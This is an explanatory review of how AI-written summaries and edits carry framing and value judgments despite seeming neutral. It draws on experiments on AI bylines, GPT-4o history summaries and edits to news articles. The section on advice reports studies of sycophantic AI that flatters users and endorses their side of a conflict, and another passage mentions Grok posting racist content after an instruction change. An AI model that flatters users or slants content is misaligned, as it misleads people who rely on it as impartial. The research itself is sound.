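# Perceived neutrality of AI-generated text and the value judgments in its framing

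## Framing, value judgments and four meanings of "neutral"

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. People use them to summarise articles and records, draft and edit their own writing, and look things up. The output tends to read as even-handed, with a level tone and no open partisanship. But condensing or rewriting a text requires choosing which facts to keep, what to call things and what to put first, and those choices can favour one view of a person, product or dispute. Psychologists and communication scholars call this framing, and they had studied it in newspapers, surveys and speeches for decades before people used language models to summarise news.

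### Framing in texts and in decisions

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as a choice to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgment or remedy. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and praised American support for the other side.

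Salience is how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. A writer can raise it through placement, repetition or by tying a fact to a familiar symbol. Entman held that leaving an interpretation out matters as much as putting one in. Salience also depends on what readers already believe, so a researcher who finds a frame in a text still has to test readers separately to show that it influenced them.

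In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) define a "decision frame" as the decision-maker's own conception of the options, their outcomes and the chances involved. The wording of a problem partly controls this frame. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another 155 respondents read the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400. Tversky and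 Kahneman attribute the difference to people avoiding risk when they see gains and accepting it when they see losses.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes equivalence frames from emphasis frames. An equivalence frame states the same fact in a more or less favourable form, such as 95 percent employment or 5 percent unemployment. An emphasis frame emphasises some considerations over others, as when one speaker treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another treats it as a matter of public safety. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. Summarising is mostly choosing what to include, so emphasis frames are also the kind to expect most often in AI summaries.

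The distinction is not entirely clean. Brugman points out that a speaker who says two-thirds of voters favour a policy, when it would be equally accurate to say one-third oppose it, hints at their own view. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) find the two categories too coarse because they group small grammatical changes with complete changes of subject. They sort frames by the part of the language that the writer alters, which is more practical for analysing a sentence closely.

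### One event in three sentences

Suppose that the council of Harwick, an invented town, votes 5–4 on a Monday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool in June. About 300 people swim there each week. The pool costs the town £400,000 a year and needs a new roof, and 2,100 residents have signed a petition to keep it. Three writers, all accurate and all calm, might put it like this:

- "Harwick's councillors voted 5–4 on Monday to shut the Mill Lane pool, which 300 people use each week and 2,100 residents had petitioned to keep."
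- "Harwick council voted on Monday to retire the Mill Lane pool, which needs a new roof and costs the town £400,000 a year."
- "The Mill Lane pool, which needs a new roof, will close in June, although 2,100 Harwick residents had signed a petition to keep it."

People retire worn-out equipment, so "retire" implies that the pool was past its useful life, while "shut" implies that somebody took away something that worked. Much smaller differences in wording can also affect readers' judgments. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read that a man had come back either "totally" or "utterly" changed. "Utterly" tends to appear alongside negative words, and those who read it judged the man colder and less competent than those who read "totally" did.

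Each writer also left out facts. The writer who chose "shut" mentions the swimmers and the petition but not the roof or the cost, so a reader cannot see why five councillors voted as they did. The writer who chose "retire" omits the swimmers, the petition and the narrow margin, so a contested decision looks like maintenance.

In the sentence that has the pool "close", the order of the facts affects how the decision comes across. The roof comes first and the petition follows in an "although" clause, which presents the roof as the reason for the decision and makes the objection seem like an afterthought. A writer who opened with the petition could use the same facts to suggest that the council had ignored its residents. Experiments on descriptions of people also suggest that order matters. In one that Flusberg and colleagues cite, participants who heard a good trait first described the person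 more favourably than those who heard a bad one first.

That sentence also leaves out who is closing the pool, which simply "will close". *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such wording by giving 2,402 people a news story about a police killing and varying the grammar, from an officer who kills a man, through "a man was killed", to a man who simply dies. The less directly the wording connected the officer to the killing, the less readers held the officer responsible and the less they wanted penalties. The effect shrank when the story mentioned that the victim had a weapon; the plain passive then made little difference, though removing the officer altogether still did. *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky) likewise found that small differences in grammar influence how much people blame and punish those involved in an accident.

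A fourth writer could include every fact about Mill Lane and use the plain verb "close". That report would be fairer, but the writer would still have to choose which fact to put first. Flusberg and colleagues conclude that framing is unavoidable in this sense, because every message takes one form and not another. This does not mean that all forms are equally slanted.

### Tone and position

A program that scores emotional tone would probably rate all three Harwick sentences close to neutral, although they lean different ways on the closure. Researchers therefore distinguish sentiment, which is how positive or negative the wording is, from stance, which is the position a text takes for or against something. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. His example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", is cheerful in tone but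 hostile to Trump. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, note that negative sentiment about a protest can go with a supportive stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that opposes legal abortion in unemotional wording.

Researchers have often used sentiment as a stand-in for opinion, and it is easy to compute. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) examines channels that describe the same events from opposed political positions, where a sentiment score measures the emotion but not the political direction. In 1993, Entman made a related criticism of researchers who add up favourable and unfavourable statements as if readers noticed all of them equally.

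Stance is hard to measure because the researcher must fix a target in advance and because it depends on what a reader would infer, which varies with what the reader knows. Burnham assembled tweets and newsletter sentences to test how well programs detect approval of President Trump. Human coders disagreed on 19.5 percent of the texts that contained the word "Trump" and 34 percent of those that did not. Any figure for the stance of AI-written text is subject to some of the same uncertainty.

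### Four things "neutral" can mean

People who call a text neutral may mean that nobody wrote it to persuade, but such a text can still sway readers. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no sign that station ownership or political leaning explained the evasive grammar in American television news about police killings. Reports were more evasive when the police department's own statement was, so it is more likely that reporters copied the grammar along with the facts. A user who asks a language model for a plain summary may likewise get a slanted one, even though the user doesn't want to persuade anyone.

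Fidelity is the degree to which a summary or an edit keeps the meaning and the evaluation of its source, so checking it requires comparing two texts. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) print two summaries of one BBC article. A human writer reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had gone on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A language model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi regard both as compatible with the facts, but the model's version contains an evaluation that the human one lacks. Whether the model's version is unfaithful depends on whether the BBC's reporter had already treated the affair as a scandal.

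Balance concerns the sides of a dispute. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objectivity and still leave readers with one dominant interpretation, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not make a rival interpretation equally easy to find. Someone also has to decide which sides count, including in tests of political neutrality for language models. By Entman's account, American coverage before the Gulf War offered competing facts and arguments about two options, immediate war and sanctions with war likely later, but rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as a third.

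Finally, perceived neutrality is readers' belief that a text takes no side. Readers can miss a bias or perceive one in balanced content. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study in which people read that girls do just as well as boys at maths. The sentence makes boys the standard of comparison, and readers came away thinking boys were more naturally gifted. Yet Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that participants rated such statements as fairly egalitarian when asked directly, though they add that the statements' effect on beliefs about ability is not inevitable. Khatiwada and colleagues found that news articles with balanced content but extreme wording struck readers as more biased. With 45 readers for each version, that result is suggestive at best. Perceived neutrality can also change while the text stays the same, through the machine heuristic (the mental shortcut that a machine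 is more objective than a person) or hostile media perception (the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against them).

Even in ordinary cases, a text can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a column in Harwick's newspaper might argue for closing the pool, citing the roof and the £400,000 and dismissing the petition as nostalgia. A reader asks a language model for a summary and gets: "The Mill Lane pool costs £400,000 a year and needs a new roof. Nostalgia is a poor reason to keep it open." The reader wanted information, and nobody asked the model to persuade. The summary is faithful, since it includes both the columnist's facts and the verdict. It is not balanced, because it leaves out the swimmers and the petitioners' reasons, which the column never gave. The model could add them from other sources, but the result would no longer be a summary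 of the column.

Whether the summary seems neutral depends partly on its leaving out the words "the columnist argues". Without them, it presents the columnist's verdict as a fact about pools. Someone checking strictly whether the summary is faithful to the column might also object to that.

### How a lean enters the output

Some of the framing in a model's answers comes from its training text. A model learns which words tend to follow which, so it picks up the writers' habits, including what they call things and which facts they think worth mentioning. Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. The raters' tastes and guidelines can therefore affect the tone and emphasis of every later answer.

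Training seems to affect framing. Pastorino and Moosavi compared 27 systems and found that models with extra training on one-sentence BBC summaries produced framed summaries less often than their base versions did, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points. The systems are old, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the newest, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Human writers also framed their summaries, in 31 percent of cases for health and science and about 53 percent for politics by the same measure.

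The operator, the company that runs the service, can also put standing instructions before every request, and users normally can't see them. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. The paper notes that most biases are far subtler and lie in nuance and emphasis.

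The framing of text that a user supplies may also affect how a model writes about it. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) rewrote 1,000 real sentences in a positive or negative light and compared eleven models' responses with human judgments of sentiment. The models' responses shifted much as people's did. The study tested how models read text, not how they write it, but it makes an effect on their writing plausible.

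Shu and colleagues distinguish latent bias, a lean in the output that no user asked for, from prompted bias, a lean that someone introduced by instruction. They count only users' instructions as prompting, so they discuss Grok under latent bias. Grok fits better under prompted bias, because a company can read, change or delete its own instruction but cannot do the same with a lean the model acquired in training. A reader who sees only the output cannot tell the two kinds of bias apart.

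Even a model's default behaviour is hard to observe without influencing it. Shu and colleagues got "default" summaries from OpenAI's GPT-4o by telling it to act as a historian and teacher, which is itself an instruction, though an innocuous one. To check whether that instruction caused the lean, they repeated the exercise with a simpler message, and the lean persisted.

### Two measures of effect

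Experiments on framing have to express how far a text moved its readers. Suppose that 200 people read the Harwick sentence with "shut", another 200 read the one with "retire", and all of them rate their support for the closure from 1 to 5. The averages are 3.0 and 3.2. A gap of 0.2 is more impressive if nearly everyone gave similar answers than if the answers ran all over the scale. Cohen's d allows for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.0, then

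d = (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.2

which researchers usually call small. Someone who drew one reader at random from each group would find the "retire" reader more favourable about 56 times in 100, ties aside, where 50 would mean no difference. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap would give a d of 0.4.

The average marginal effect is the average change in the outcome that a condition causes, measured in the units of the scale. Here it is 0.2 points, however widely the scores are spread. An average can hide differences between groups. If half the readers swim at Mill Lane and don't change their ratings, while the other half move by 0.4 points, the average is still 0.2. Researchers therefore often report the effect for each group, as Shu and colleagues do for liberal, moderate and conservative readers. Shu and colleagues also report Cohen's d. One of their comparisons shows a gap of 0.1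 on a five-point scale and a d of 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7.

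## How readers judge bias in text credited to an AI

Whether a text seems neutral depends partly on who readers think wrote it. Researchers study this with byline experiments, in which everyone reads the same words and only the author's name changes, so any average difference in their judgments comes from the name. These experiments show little about how readers react to what language models write, since the text doesn't have to come from a model.

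### The machine heuristic and hostile media perception

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) traces the machine heuristic, the shortcut of treating machines as more objective than people, to a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass. People in that experiment thought news more credible when they believed a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it. Sundar later made the shortcut part of a wider theory of how the features of a technology prompt people to judge content by rules of thumb. A reader who sees a story credited to a machine may assume that machines have no political preferences or grudges, and decide that the story is unbiased without looking at it closely.

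Vallone and colleagues described hostile media perception in 1985, when they found that partisans thought even-handed news coverage favoured their opponents, while people without a side thought it neutral. Later researchers found the same effect in coverage of abortion, election campaigns and global warming, and a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results found a small to moderate effect.

The supposed author can affect readers' judgments of bias as much as the content does. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Gunther and Liebhart, who gave partisans an article about genetically modified food. Those who believed a journalist had written it showed strong hostile media perception, while those who believed a student had written the same article showed none. If readers are reacting to journalists, removing the journalist's name should reduce this perception, and the machine heuristic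 suggests that crediting an AI instead would be especially effective. Cloudy and colleagues had already found some support for this idea, but their participants saw only a bland headline about a report on abortion, with no arguments to object to.

### One gun-regulation article, three bylines

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on a full article in two preregistered American experiments in September and November 2022. The 1,197 participants read the same article, supposedly from USA Today, with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. The byline named a journalist, Charlie Miller, an AI, JAMIE, or both. Participants rated the author's bias on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as whether the author opposed gun regulations.

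The AI byline lowered perceived bias by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, compared with the journalist's byline. The standard deviation was about 1.4 in each, so Cohen's d was roughly 0.4 and 0.3. Readers on the whole did not find the author very biased, with the average rating below the middle of the scale in both experiments. The joint byline made no reliable difference overall. Huh and colleagues suggest that readers may have suspected the journalist of using only the parts of the AI's material that suited him.

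Before showing anyone the article, they had also asked about attitudes to AI. They expected the AI byline to work best on people who liked AI, but found the reverse:

| Attitude to AI | Change in perceived bias, first experiment | Change in perceived bias, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Moderate | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Positive | −0.25 (no reliable effect) | 0.01 (no reliable effect) |

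The machine heuristic does not easily explain this result. If an AI byline works because readers believe machines are objective, it should work best on people who think well of machines. Huh and colleagues propose instead that people with low or middling opinions of AI expected a poor article, found a professional one and credited JAMIE for exceeding their expectations. That could be right, but the study did not measure readers' expectations. It is also unclear why a reader pleasantly surprised by JAMIE's competence would conclude that JAMIE has no view on guns.

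The machine heuristic could still hold in a narrower form. The attitude questions asked about such things as whether AI will benefit humankind, and somebody can dread AI while still assuming that it has no stake in gun control. The absence of a journalist may also have reduced perceived bias more than the presence of a machine did, which would fit the joint byline's failure to reduce it overall. However, in the second experiment the joint byline did lower perceived bias by 0.46 points among people with positive attitudes to AI, as the heuristic predicts.

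There is also some doubt about which group had the more negative attitude toward AI. The paper prints the attitude scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 7 for "disagree", gives "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" as a sample item, and does not mention reversing the scores. If that description is accurate and complete, the "negative" group liked AI most, and the original prediction came true. A misprint or an unreported reversal seems more likely, since the paper prints its scale for willingness to share the article in the same direction but treats high scores as more willingness. The case against the machine heuristic depends on which way the attitude scale ran.

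Two other features of the study limit how far the result generalizes. Huh and colleagues dropped about a fifth of their recruits for failing a check on whether they had noticed the byline, so the effect applies to readers who notice who wrote an article. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all the participants judged an AI author before they had used a modern chatbot.

### Less biased but less trusted

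Other byline experiments have had mixed results. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic* (2026) notes that some found readers preferred automated authors, some found they preferred humans, and some found hardly any difference. The results may differ partly because some researchers asked about bias and others about credibility, quality or trust.

In an experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (Hong, Chang and Tewksbury, 2025), participants considered AI journalists less biased than human ones, as the machine heuristic predicts, but they trusted the human journalists more and felt more positive about them. Because both results come from the same experiment, a difference between samples or articles cannot explain the contrast.

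Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, studied how AI news competes with partisan outlets. In a conjoint experiment in September 2024, they showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts carrying news headlines. They randomly varied each post's outlet, author, topic, political slant and number of likes so that they could estimate the effect of each. The outlet was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News", which participants believed worked without human intervention. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and half chose the one they would rather read.

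AI News had no reliable advantage over outlets from the opposing side, although Zoizner and colleagues had expected it to do better because people would see it as neutral. Participants picked posts from outlets on their own side as more trustworthy 64 percent of the time, against 41 percent for AI News and 40 percent for outlets on the other side. For reading, the figures were 58, 45 and 42 percent. Some of the same-side outlets' lead probably came from their headlines, since Fox News never carried a pro-Democratic headline and MSNBC never carried a pro-Republican one. With the other features held constant, same-side outlets led AI News by 15 points on trust and 8 on reading, and AI News still had no reliable advantage over the opposing side.

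Participants had never heard of AI News, which probably hurt its ratings. But AI bylines also did badly on posts from familiar outlets, and across the whole experiment, a post with a human author's name was 11 percentage points more likely to be chosen as the more trustworthy than one with an AI's. Even participants who trusted AI in general rated AI News about as low as opposing outlets. Forcing people to choose between two posts may exaggerate preferences that would hardly matter in a real news feed, where they can scroll past both.

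None of this shows that readers thought AI News was biased, because Zoizner and colleagues did not ask them about bias. A reader can judge a source less biased without trusting it, since trust also depends on accuracy and accountability. A Harwick resident might accept that a program has no feelings about the Mill Lane pool and still doubt that it got the cost of the roof right, or wonder who would answer for a mistake.

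Adding a human to the byline may make an article seem more trustworthy but also more biased. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications (2026) describes a study by Nah, Liu and Chen in which people considered articles by an AI and a journalist together more trustworthy than articles by an AI alone. In the gun-regulation experiments, adding the journalist mostly cancelled the AI's advantage in seeming less biased. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies and their readers were different, but a newsroom that wanted to look impartial might choose a different byline from one that wanted to look reliable.

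### Advice that takes the user's side

People also use AI as a supposedly impartial adviser in their private lives. Models often fail at this because of sycophancy, or agreeing with users or flattering them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

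Cheng and colleagues also collected participants' written impressions of the AI and had GPT-4o mark those that described it as objective, fair or unbiased, including remarks that it was balanced or didn't simply side with the user. GPT-4o marked 7 percent of the impressions of the agreeable AI and 8 percent of those of the disagreeable one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that it misses anyone who thought the AI was objective but didn't write it down.

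These percentages are small, so they don't show that most users mistake flattery for objectivity. But the adviser's behaviour had strikingly little effect on how people described it. In the live conversations neither version was neutral, since each had instructions to reach a fixed verdict whatever the user said. People who praised the disagreeable AI for its objectivity were therefore as mistaken as those who praised the agreeable one. There was no neutral adviser for comparison, and one would have been hard to build because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

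In the version of their paper published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. "Frequently" overstates it if the rate was near 7 percent. They also added a more direct test, in which another 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. This time the researchers asked everyone how objective the adviser seemed. The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply increased their certainty that they were right and reduced their willingness to make amends. The researchers measured perceived objectivity without varying it, so some other trait of those readers could explain the stronger effect.

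In the same experiment, participants trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much as when they thought it came from a person. Distrust of the kind that Zoizner and colleagues found may therefore keep people from choosing an AI source without protecting them from its influence once they have read it. Labels that disclose AI authorship may likewise lower readers' trust in a text without reducing its effect on their views.

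### Edits that move towards the middle

In all these experiments, readers knew or thought they knew whether an AI was involved. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) hid that information and varied the text instead. They had GPT-4o edit 11 human-written news articles, mostly on politics and social issues, and write its own article on the same subject as each. Six people then rated the anonymous articles from −3 to +3 for racial bias, gender bias, political lean, tone and apparent factuality.

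Edited articles generally moved towards the middle of the scales. Articles that raters had placed on the left shifted about 0.7 points to the right, and articles on the right shifted about 0.75 points to the left. Articles hostile to racial minorities became 0.75 points less hostile, and favourable ones became slightly less favourable. Kaeberlein and Alikhani welcome the drop in hostility but worry about the drop in favourability. They argue that a measured tone can weaken critical perspectives on human rights and give minorities less of a voice in articles about them.

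Their results support this worry only weakly. Favourable articles lost 0.125 points on the racial scale after editing and 0.42 when GPT-4o wrote its own version, but neither change was statistically significant. Of the 20 shifts for which the paper reports a test, only two were significant, and one would be expected by chance alone. Chance may also explain part of the movement towards the middle. When a few people rate something on a rough scale, the most extreme scores are partly due to chance, so a second set of ratings will tend to be milder even if the text stays the same. Rating the unedited articles twice would have shown how much of the shift came from GPT-4o.

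Raters also found edited articles more factual than the originals, by 0.3 points on average, but found articles that GPT-4o wrote itself less factual. They tended to find politer articles more truthful, so Kaeberlein and Alikhani suspect that editing can make a poor argument more convincing by making it more polite. This is again tentative, but it would matter a good deal, because the edit need not add any evidence. An automated bias detector was little help in spotting such effects, since it matched the human ratings of tone only 18 percent of the time and classed almost every neutral article as left-leaning.

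On the racial-bias scale, moving towards neutral can make an article worse as well as better. An article about immigration that called immigrants "invaders" might score −3, one that quoted the people affected might score +3, and one that ignored the racial minorities involved would score 0 by default. Deleting either the slur or the quotations would therefore move an article's score closer to neutral.

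An edit can remove a value judgment or replace it with another, depending on what it cuts. Suppose a Harwick reporter writes that "callous" councillors closed the pool and quotes a disabled swimmer who has nowhere else to exercise. Cutting "callous" removes the reporter's judgment and keeps all the facts. The article would also be calmer without the swimmer's quote, but cutting it adds a judgment that her situation matters less than what stays in. Kaeberlein and Alikhani's raters scored whole articles, so their results cannot show which kind of cut GPT-4o was making.

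Softer wording can have the same effect without removing anyone. If a reporter has good evidence that police tortured detainees, changing the report to say that detainees "raised concerns about their treatment" makes it sound more neutral. But it also makes the evidence seem weaker than it is, and presents torture as a mere disagreement between the police and the detainees.

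## Two historical events summarised by GPT-4o and by Wikipedia

The byline experiments varied the supposed author of the same text. Shu and colleagues instead varied the text, giving people factually accurate but differently framed accounts of the same events to see whether the framing would change their political opinions.

### Four versions of the same history

One event was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which a coalition of student groups in California campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The strikers failed, but the students succeeded, and many universities set up Ethnic Studies departments.

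In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) appear to describe the same experiment, with matching events, versions and number of participants, but they analyse what people learned instead of what they thought afterwards. The experiment took place in spring 2024 with 1,912 people who resembled the American population in age, education, political ideology and other respects. Each person read about both events in one of four versions. One was the Wikipedia article, which the researchers lightly edited to match the length of the others. GPT-4o wrote the other three, one of them with its default framing.

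To produce the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, along with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give. They then asked for the summary. None of the survey answers concerned the two events, so any slant in the history had to come from opinions on other subjects.

After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice causes. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

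| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant, and the results were similar for each event. Yale University's press release, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), describes the outcome as opinions "about the two events", but the questions were broader. That makes the effect more surprising, because a few paragraphs about 1919 had to influence what people thought about strikes in general.

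The effect of the default version was still small. A randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, ignoring ties. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it was. On their scale, 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal, so 3.47 and 3.57 fall on either side of the halfway point, 3.5.

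### How an accurate summary can change opinions

Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He suspects the effect appeared because few people knew the events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot would probably have changed nobody's mind. Readers who already know an event can fill in what a summary leaves out, and many have firm opinions about it, while someone who has never heard of the Seattle strike has to rely on the summary.

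Accurate summaries of the strike can differ widely. To take two invented examples, one might report that 65,000 people stopped work to support shipyard workers who wanted higher pay, that strikers served up to 30,000 meals a day and kept the hospitals' laundry going, and that the police made no arrests connected with the strike. Another might report that 65,000 people shut down the city, that leaflets urged them to follow Russia's example, that the mayor called the strike an attempted revolution, and that it collapsed with the shipyard dispute unresolved. When readers then answer a question about strikes, those who read the first summary have an orderly strike in mind, while those who read the second have in mind one that frightened the authorities and achieved little.

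A writer summarising the student protests could similarly focus on the new departments and the lack of minority teachers, or on the months of disrupted classes and the fights between students and police. Each account would give readers a different example to think of when they consider whether universities should teach for social justice.

GPT-4o's summaries differed from Wikipedia's articles in readability as well as framing. They tended to have shorter sentences and scored as easier to read on two standard formulas. Karell and colleagues also found that people who read the default version answered more factual questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia (d = 0.48, more than three times the effect on opinions). Perhaps the default version changed opinions more because people took in more of it. If both texts mentioned the strikers' meals but only GPT-4o's readers remembered them, opinions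 could differ even if the two texts had the same slant.

Easier reading cannot explain all of the results, because people who read the conservative version also remembered more than Wikipedia's readers, and slightly more than readers of the other two AI versions, yet their opinions moved the other way. The gap of about 0.3 points between the liberal and conservative versions is therefore good evidence that framing matters, since GPT-4o wrote both. The gap of 0.1 between the default version and Wikipedia is harder to interpret. A fifth group could have read Wikipedia articles that a human editor had simplified without changing their facts or emphasis.

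### No clear effect within any one group

Shu and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal version made all three groups more liberal, by 0.21 points for liberals, 0.18 for moderates and 0.19 for conservatives. The conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points in the conservative direction but had no statistically significant effect on moderates or liberals. The default version had no statistically significant effect on any group.

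This does not necessarily contradict the overall result. Each version had about 480 readers, or about 160 in each ideological group if the groups were roughly equal in size. Given how widely the answers varied, a difference within a group would have had to be roughly 0.15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment would usually have missed a real effect of 0.1 points.

Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian analyses, which can weigh the evidence for there being no effect. They found moderate support for the default version having no effect in each group: liberals, moderates and conservatives. Taken literally, these results are inconsistent with any effect on readers as a whole.

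At least two explanations could reconcile these results. A Bayesian analysis of this kind compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects that the researchers choose. If most of that range consists of larger effects, a small but real effect can count as evidence for no effect. Alternatively, the people who read the default version may by chance have included slightly more liberals than those who read Wikipedia. The overall averages would then differ even if the text had no effect, and the difference would shrink once the researchers compared liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives.

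The evidence that deliberate liberal framing changes opinions is fairly strong, since the effect appears overall and in every group. The evidence for latent bias is weaker because it depends on one small difference that appears only when the groups are combined.

### Wikipedia as a baseline for neutrality

The experiment measured the default version only against Wikipedia. If GPT-4o's readers ended up 0.1 points more liberal than Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's text may have been slanted to the left, Wikipedia's to the right, or both to the left by different amounts. All four groups read something, so the experiment did not record what similar people would have thought without reading anything. The middle of the scale can't serve as a neutral baseline either, since a score of 3 marks a moderate opinion, not the effect a neutral text should have.

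Karell and colleagues write that no source can be "unbiased", and that they wanted to compare GPT-4o with something people would otherwise consult. Wikipedia is a sensible choice for that purpose because, when they searched, it was the top Google result for the Seattle strike and the second for the student protests, excluding Google's own AI summary. They used the current versions of the articles, reasoning that heavily revised articles tend to be more neutral. The comparison therefore shows what may happen when people switch from Wikipedia to a chatbot, whichever of the two is closer to the truth.

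The comparison with Wikipedia is less useful for deciding whether GPT-4o is biased, because Wikipedia's editors cannot avoid framing either. An article that many people have revised can still reflect assumptions that most of them share, and making its editing history public does not remove the slant. Part of the case for Wikipedia is that a reader who suspects a slant can look up who added a sentence and how other editors responded, which is impossible with a chatbot's answer. In Yale University's press release, Karell contrasts Wikipedia's emphasis on transparent editing with the opaque development of chatbots.

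The choice of encyclopedia would also affect the baseline. After the experiment, xAI announced Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its chatbot Grok would write. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* compares 17,790 pairs of articles on the same subjects and classifies about a third as highly similar and the rest as clearly different. Grokipedia's articles were longer on average and harder to read, and had fewer references for their length. These measures concern wording and style, so they do not show which encyclopedia is more slanted. But the two differ a good deal, so GPT-4o might have looked more or less liberal compared with Grokipedia.

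One comparison involves only the GPT-4o summaries. Readers of the default version scored 0.10 points below readers of the liberal version and 0.21 points above readers of the conservative version. The default version's effect was therefore closer to that of the liberal version, which is consistent with a liberal lean. But this interpretation assumes that the two slanted versions were equally extreme. Shu and colleagues suggest that they may not have been, because instructions to write from a conservative position may have conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

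### Beyond two events and one model

Both events were protests that the political left tends to favour, so a summary that merely favoured protesters would look liberal in this experiment. Shu and colleagues partly address this by analysing GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and found that these still tended to have a liberal framing. If GPT-4o's summaries favoured whoever was protesting, its accounts of anti-union protests should have leaned conservative. Shu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may need explicit instructions to produce conservative framing, while liberal framing can appear with or without them.

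The race riots are less informative because an account that dwells on the victims of a racist mob might count as liberally framed, even though plenty of conservatives would write it the same way. Nobody tested whether the summaries in the further analysis changed readers' opinions, so the evidence that default framing affects people still comes from the strike and the student protests.

The result also comes from very few texts. Karell and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero, and everyone in a group read the same two summaries. With nearly 500 readers per version, the study estimated the effect of those particular texts fairly precisely, but it cannot show how much the effect would vary if GPT-4o wrote about the same events twenty times or if users worded their requests differently.

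GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. Shu and colleagues note that latent bias may vary between models, so their result can't be used to infer how strongly, or even in which direction, a current model leans. Chatbots have also become more personalised. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can draw on details from a user's earlier conversations, such as where the user works, when it answers a political question. The researchers had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory switched on and off. An experiment on personalised historical summaries would need a similar design, because there may be no single default summary that everyone reads.

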